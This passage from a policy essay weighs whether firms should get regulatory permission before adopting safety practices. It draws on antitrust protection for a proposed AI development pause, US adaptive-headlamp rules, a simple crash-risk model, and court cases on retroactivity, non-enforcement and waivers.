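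A statutory safe harbour would bind private plaintiffs. The CATS Act would also cover state antitrust law, to the extent that it is consistent with federal law, by borrowing a definition from the 2015 cybersecurity act. Because that act may have expired, Congress would be wise to write out the definition.

The cybersecurity precedent shows how long this can take. Congress passed the 2015 act 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, finds that the length of the software tasks these models can complete doubles about every four months, which would mean a 32-fold increase in 20 months.

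An American statute would not bind foreign authorities. A pause would also keep new models off the European market, so the European Commission could investigate it, and the companies would have to show that it met the four conditions for an exception under EU law. A pause may need China's participation to be effective. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily complained that the rules of Amodei's proposed club were written before anyone announced who would be invited. US antitrust protection would not bring Chinese companies into the agreement or stop them from overtaking its members.

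A legal duty to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A legal duty would also address part of the objection about entrenched companies, because the government would decide when to stop. The leading companies could still lobby for thresholds that suited them, though. Even the subscribers who are suing accept that the companies may ask for such a law. The law would protect only the pause it required, so if it required a two-month pause and the companies agreed on six months, they would need another defence for the remaining four.

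The Frontier Act, a House bill from July, contains a limited version of this. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company's rivals could continue developing AI unless the secretary stopped them as well, and they would still need antitrust protection if they wanted to pause too.

The bill's sponsors are now rewriting it. In November one of them, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the prospects for regulation. But Trump can still veto a bill, and he has shown little interest in a slowdown.

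## Whether permission should come before or after the practice

A firm that acts before getting permission doesn't know whether its new practice will improve safety or reduce it, although the outcomes of two cases make asking first look like a mistake. The AI companies asked for permission before they had publicly agreed to slow down, and their customers sued them anyway. Groendyke fitted its lamps without permission, was ticketed, and got its exemption four years later, but the lamps could have caused crashes instead of preventing them.

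### Arguments for acting first

The simplest argument for letting firms act before they get permission is that waiting hurts people. If a new decompression method is safer, tunnel workers who use the old one while OSHA considers an application face an unnecessary risk, and later approval doesn't help them. The reply is that the firm only believes its method is safer. Creekstone was just as convinced that it should test all its cattle, though the tests would have found almost nothing.

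Acting first can also produce the evidence that regulators demand, as Groendyke's unauthorised trial did. But a firm that experiments illegally chooses where to run the trial, what to count and which results to publish. A supervised trial gives better data, but it is a good alternative only where the regulator approves trials much faster than it approves the practices.

A more principled argument is that rules are means to an end. A contractor who protects tunnel workers better by using oxygen is serving the purpose of the decompression tables, and it seems perverse to punish him. But a firm may not know every purpose a rule serves. The ban on flashing lamps also helps motorists recognise a brake light at a glance, which a haulier thinking about its own crashes could easily overlook.

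### Arguments for asking first

A firm that acts before getting permission judges its own safety claim, usually with money at stake. Defenders of this approach can answer that the firm knows its own operations better than any regulator, and that the law sometimes lets firms make such judgments, as EU law does for developers that use sensitive data to test for bias. These developers must record their reasons, which helps an authority catch a bad decision, but only after the developer has acted on it.

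The danger grows with the number of firms. Suppose ten firms are considering using the same harmful device, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one will use it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This matters much more if one firm's mistake affects everybody than if it endangers only that firm's operations.

Acting before getting permission also puts rivals that obey the rule at a disadvantage. Intellistop asked for permission first and was refused, while Groendyke had been using its own lamps for years before it applied. A regulator can remove the advantage by opening the permission to every firm, but the firms that waited will still have lost time. Large firms can also afford fines and lawyers more easily than small ones, so if firms routinely acted first, it would add to the worry about entrenchment that the AI companies' request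 raised.

When a firm adopts a practice before getting permission, other people bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, such as the motorist behind the truck or the users whose messages Google and others went on scanning without legal cover. Requiring the firm to apply first gives them a chance to object. But waiting for permission also exposes people to risks they didn't agree to, such as a motorist who dies because the truck had only steady lamps. Whether permission should come first depends largely on whether the practice adds a protection, as Groendyke's strobe did, or replaces one.

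Finally, once a practice has turned out well, a regulator has every reason to forgive the firm for breaking the rule, which encourages other firms to break rules too. The regulator can remove part of this incentive by allowing the practice from now on but still punishing the earlier breach. It can't easily correct for failures it never hears about. Firms whose illegal experiments succeed apply for exemptions, while those whose experiments fail remove the equipment without telling it, so a regulator that judges by the applications it receives will overestimate how well acting first works.

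### Adaptive headlamps

Requiring permission first can delay a safer practice. Carmakers waited for permission to use adaptive headlamps in the United States while European drivers were already using them. These headlamps keep the high beam on all the time, with a camera to detect other vehicles and software to dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. The US lighting standard provided for a high beam and a low beam but not for a mixture of the two.

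Europe approved adaptive driving beam headlights in 2006, and cars there had them from 2012, according to Mobility Engineering's *Forvia Hella ready to light the night with ADB*. Toyota began petitioning the US regulator, NHTSA, in 2013, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Advanced Headlights Approved By NHTSA* (2022). NHTSA proposed a rule in October 2018. In November 2021 the infrastructure law required it to finish by late 2023, and it issued the final rule in February 2022, more than a year and a half early, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA to Allow Adaptive Driving Beam Headlights on New Vehicles* (2022) reported. The process had taken about nine years. NHTSA probably did most of the work before Congress set a deadline, since it issued the rule only three months after the law passed.

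The rule lifted the ban but also set performance requirements (NHTSA, 2022), which seem to have delayed the lamps further. Rivian became the first company to offer them in the United States in 2024, and by August 2026 Tesla was the only other one, according to Axios' *Rivian's smart headlights outshine in the U.S* (2026).

One obstacle is that the US rule requires manufacturers to test a headlamp separately on each model, whereas Europe approves it once for every car that uses it. Another is the US limit on glare, which the low beams on ordinary cars today would fail, according to Michael Larson, a General Motors engineer who led the industry's work on a test standard. He told Mobility Engineering that NHTSA had derived the limit from headlamps mounted about two feet off the ground, lower than anyone now mounts them. BMW told Axios that it needs new hardware to comply, not just new software.

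Carmakers would benefit from an easier test, but Matthew Brumbelow of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, agrees with them. He told Axios that manufacturers would probably have to build a system that was "more complex and less effective at the same time" to meet the US requirements. Carmakers and suppliers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and some wanted it to adopt the industry's own test, which European systems could have passed with few changes. The agency refused in December 2024, nearly three years after issuing the rule, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Denial of petitions for reconsideration* shows that it rejected every petition.

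NHTSA had a reason to be strict because it receives many complaints about glare, and the drivers who suffer from it didn't choose the other car's headlamps. In October 2025 IIHS found that glare contributes to only a tiny fraction of night-time crashes. This weakens the case for the glare limit, though the fraction may be small partly because existing rules keep glare down. It is also possible to pass the test. Rivian designed its lamps for it from scratch, revised the software every two weeks and says it passed within months. Older carmakers have to redesign systems they already sell elsewhere. Audi first sold such lamps in 2013 and expected to offer them to Americans in late 2026.

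It is hard to say how many people the delay hurt. About half of fatal US crashes happen in the dark, and a 2019 study suggested that widespread use of the lamps could prevent thousands of crashes involving pedestrians and others, according to Automotive Fleet. Widespread use takes a long time, because drivers get the lamps only when they buy a new car. A year's delay still loses, in total, one full year of the eventual benefit, because the country stays a year behind until nearly all cars have the lamps. This assumes that nothing better replaces the lamps in the meantime.

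This doesn't mean Toyota should have sold the lamps illegally. It would have had to recall the cars, and the prospect of a recall deters a carmaker far more than a roadside ticket deters a haulier. Nobody needed to break US law to find out how the lamps performed, because Europeans were driving with them. A small US trial was also possible, since NHTSA could at that time exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's cars a year for the field evaluation of a new safety feature. A trial of that size would not have shown an effect on crashes, but it could have shown whether American drivers found the lamps dazzling, which is what the argument was about.

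### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that a haulier has 100 rear-end crashes a year and is considering a new brake lamp. If the lamp works, it prevents g crashes a year. If it confuses motorists, it causes h more. The haulier thinks that the chance it works is p. Using the lamp for a year then prevents, on average, pg − (1 − p)h crashes. That is above zero, so acting beats waiting, when

p > h ÷ (g + h)

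Suppose g is 34, close to the reduction Groendyke reported, and h is 20, an invented figure. The threshold is then 20 ÷ 54, or 37%. On these figures the haulier should fit the lamp even if it thinks the lamp is somewhat more likely to fail than to work, because success would prevent more crashes than failure would cause.

The firm's private threshold may be lower than that. If other people bear half the harm and the firm ignores their share, it counts h as 10 and will act when p exceeds 10 ÷ 44, or 23%. If the firm instead counts all the harm but also faces a fine that costs it as much as ten crashes, the threshold rises to 30 ÷ 54, or 56%. A moderate fine can therefore stop firms that are only hopeful but not those with good grounds for confidence.

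The length of the wait does not change the 37%, because a two-year wait doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss. The length matters only if the firm can learn something in the meantime. Suppose the haulier first fits the lamp to a tenth of its trailers for a year, compares them with the rest and discovers for certain whether the lamp works. It then fits every trailer if the lamp works and none if it doesn't. If it fits every trailer at the start, it has nothing to compare them with and learns nothing until the regulator answers.

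If the regulator takes two years, the trial prevents on average 0.1 × (34p − 20(1 − p)) crashes in the first year and 34p in the second, a total of 39.4p − 2. Fitting every trailer at once prevents 108p − 40, and waiting prevents none. The table shows which choice is best for different values of p.

| Time the regulator takes | Wait if p is | Run the trial if p is | Fit every trailer if p is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
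| 1 year | Below 37% | Never | Above 37% |
| 2 years | Below 5% | 5% to 55% | Above 55% |
| 4 years | Below 2% | 2% to 72% | Above 72% |
| 9 years | Below 1% | 1% to 85% | Above 85% |

If the regulator takes one year to answer, the trial ends just as the answer arrives, so its results come too late to use. With longer waits, the trial is the best choice in a wide range of cases, and even a practice that is unlikely to work is worth trying on a few trailers. A long wait also makes it riskier to fit every trailer at once, since a firm that is wrong may go on causing crashes for years without finding out.

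These results make the trial look better than it is, because a year of testing on a tenth of the fleet would not reliably show whether the lamp helps or harms. Those trailers would have about 10 crashes in the year without the lamp and 12 with a harmful one. Crash numbers vary so much by chance that in about one year in four, the trailers with the harmful lamp would have fewer than 10 crashes, and the lamp would appear to help. The haulier would need a longer or larger trial, which would put more people at risk if the lamp is harmful.

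The model also measures every harm in the same unit, which suits crashes but not message scanning. It treats mistakes as reversible. A haulier can remove a lamp, but nobody can recall an illegal image that leaks from an AI laboratory. The model leaves out the effect on other firms, which may copy the breach with worse devices. It also assumes that the regulator eventually gives the right answer on terms that firms can meet, but four years after the headlamp rule, most carmakers still could not meet its terms.

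### Forgiving the past

A firm that adopts a practice before getting permission would like the permission to cover what it has already done. US law makes this difficult. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). In 1981 the government changed how it calculated limits on the hospital costs it would reimburse under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A court struck down the change because the government had not first invited public comment. In 1984 the government followed the proper procedure, readopted the rule and backdated it to 1981. Seven hospitals had to return more than $2 million.

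The Court ruled unanimously for the hospitals, holding that an agency cannot make a retroactive rule unless Congress has expressly given it that power. Justice Scalia added that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a rule as a statement of "future effect". The government argued that it was only correcting a procedural mistake. Scalia answered that this would let agencies ignore the procedure whenever they liked and reissue the rule if a court objected. Regulators have the same worry about firms that skip the application and expect forgiveness.

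Congress can grant the power to make changes retroactive. It has since let Medicare officials backdate changes when a statute requires it or when not doing so would be against the public interest, as the law firm Akin Gump explains.

*Bowen* limits general rules more than decisions about single firms. Scalia distinguished rulemaking from adjudication, in which an agency applies the law to a particular case and may apply its decision to past events. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a statutory exemption as a kind of licence, and licensing as adjudication. An agency may therefore have more freedom to backdate one firm's exemption, as FMCSA did with Groendyke's renewals, than a change to the rule itself. The agency still needs a statute that allows the backdating.

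Congress can apply new law to past conduct more freely than agencies can, but it has to do so clearly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a co-worker had repeatedly harassed Barbara Landgraf at a plastic-bag factory in Texas. The trial court found the harassment illegal, but the law at the time offered her no damages. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a civil rights act that did. The Court held that the new damages did not apply to her case, because courts presume that a statute does not change the consequences of past conduct unless Congress says so. Congress knew how to say so, because a year before the act it had passed a bill that expressly covered earlier cases, which the president vetoed partly for that reason.

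The presumption protects plaintiffs as well as defendants, since the Court also asked whether a new law would take away existing rights. A safe harbour for AI companies would probably not defeat claims over earlier conduct unless its text said so. A company that slowed down in September and received a safe harbour the following spring would still have to defend its conduct in the months between.

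Criminal law is sometimes more generous. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires courts to apply a lighter penalty if the law introduces one after the offence. The European Court of Human Rights recognised a similar principle in 2009, in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)*. The reasoning is that a state should not go on imposing a punishment it now considers too harsh. US federal law has the opposite default. An 1871 statute preserves the old penalty unless the repealing law expressly says otherwise.

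Even in Europe, a firm can't assume that a new permission counts as a milder law. Unauthorised testing will remain a crime under the UK's planned defence for testing AI models. A developer that made illegal images in a test last year therefore could not argue that the law has since become milder on what it did.

### Declining to enforce

Because agencies can seldom legalise a past breach, they usually take no action against it. They can do so with little legal risk because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to stop the states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The FDA declined, and the prisoners sued.

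The Court held that judges should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce, partly because an agency that does nothing is not using its power against anyone's liberty or property. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing guidelines for enforcement into the statute. Justice Marshall rejected the presumption and would have let courts review such decisions with some deference to the agency.

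The ruling leaves open two questions that matter to a firm relying on an agency's tolerance. The Court did not decide whether judges could step in when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Justice Brennan, who joined the majority, wrote that the Court had also not decided whether they could review an agency's refusal to enforce a valid regulation still in force. A quiet decision to ignore one haulier's lamps is therefore very hard to challenge, while an announcement that nobody need obey the lamp rule is much easier to challenge. This is awkward because the announcement would treat all hauliers alike and let them plan, whereas the quiet decision helps only the one that happened to escape a ticket.

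### What an agency owes an applicant

A firm that asks for permission first has some legal rights, most of which go back to the D.C. Circuit's *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969). WAIT, a Chicago station, could broadcast only in the daytime because at night its signal would have interfered with a Texas station serving remote areas. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to waive the rule and proposed an aerial that would point its signal away from those areas. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable, partly because the proposal would break the rules.

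The court called that reason a tautology, since nobody needs a waiver to do something legal. It held that an agency must take a "hard look" at a well-supported request and explain its answer. A waiver procedure is a "safety valve" that makes it easier to enforce the general rule strictly in ordinary cases. But applicants face a high hurdle. The agency should grant waivers only under a stated standard and need not tolerate the "evisceration of a rule by waivers".

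WAIT gained only an explanation. The FCC reconsidered and refused again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1972), more than four years after the first rejection. Chicago already had 25 night-time services, and WAIT's signal would have caused some interference across an area with more than two million people.

WAIT had offered to give up the waiver if the FCC needed the frequency for something else. The court accepted the FCC's objection that a conditional grant would in practice create a "vested interest" and make the decision harder to reverse. That is a serious problem for limited trials, whose appeal depends on being able to stop them. A haulier that has bought 600 lamps will lobby to keep them, and so will their manufacturer. An agency can reduce the problem by keeping the trial small and deciding in advance what result would end it.

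The right to a hard look is a right to an answer but not to a quick one, as Intellistop found.

### Broad waiver powers and their critics

Congress could shorten the wait by giving agencies wider powers to waive the law. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) defends letting agencies set aside major requirements that Congress itself has enacted, as they can under No Child Left Behind and the Affordable Care Act. It distinguishes this "big waiver" from the "little waiver", which excuses exceptional individual cases. The truck exemptions are closer to the little waiver, since FMCSA excuses firms from its own regulations and not from the statute.

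Barron and Rakoff argue that Congress will write more detailed laws if it knows that an agency can correct them. Waivers also keep old statutes usable when Congress is too divided to amend them. A detailed statute also gives the agency a definite standard to match, because an instruction to be as effective as the existing scheme is more precise than an instruction to be effective. The equivalence test uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness when the existing scheme is out of date.

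Barron and Rakoff concede that the waiver power can blur responsibility. Congress can take credit for a strict law that it expects the president to waive, and leave the president to take the blame. Peter Shane, who reviewed the article favourably for Jotwell, an online law journal, adds that such powers can be badly drafted. He cites the Real ID Act, which let the homeland security secretary waive any other federal statute to build a border fence. Another reply, *A Better Defense of Big Waiver*, supports the power but rejects Barron and Rakoff's grounds for it as misguided.

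The more hostile critics worry about favouritism. In National Review (2011), the law professor Philip Hamburger compared waivers to the old power of English kings to excuse their subjects from the law, which Parliament condemned in 1689. He argued that even an official who means to help only deserving applicants will end up choosing favourites. Richard Epstein, another law professor, wrote in a column quoted by Future of Capitalism (2010) that a waiver gives one firm an advantage over its rivals, which then seek waivers themselves while trying to block the first. In a longer essay, *Government by Waiver* (2011), Epstein accepts that a complex society needs some exceptions. He is more worried that firms which depend on an agency's goodwill will stop opposing it, and that the agency will demand concessions in return. He gives the example of broadcasters, which accepted some control over their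 programmes so that the FCC would renew their licences.

These critics were writing mainly about firms and states that wanted relief from a burden. A firm that wants to take an extra precaution is a more sympathetic applicant, but the danger of favouritism is the same, as FMCSA's contrasting treatment of Intellistop and the driverless-truck operators suggests. Published standards and written reasons make such differences in treatment visible but do not prevent them. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), the first systematic empirical study of waivers and exemptions, concludes that such decisions can make regulation more efficient, but that too much discretion gives business undue influence over the law.

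Barron and Rakoff's argument fails for the AI companies' request. Congress could let the Justice Department waive the Sherman Act for safety agreements, which would be a big waiver. But the department could not judge a joint pause by whether it preserved as much competition as the Act does, because a pause is meant to suspend some competition. Congress would have to supply a different test, and so decide itself how much competition to give up for safety.
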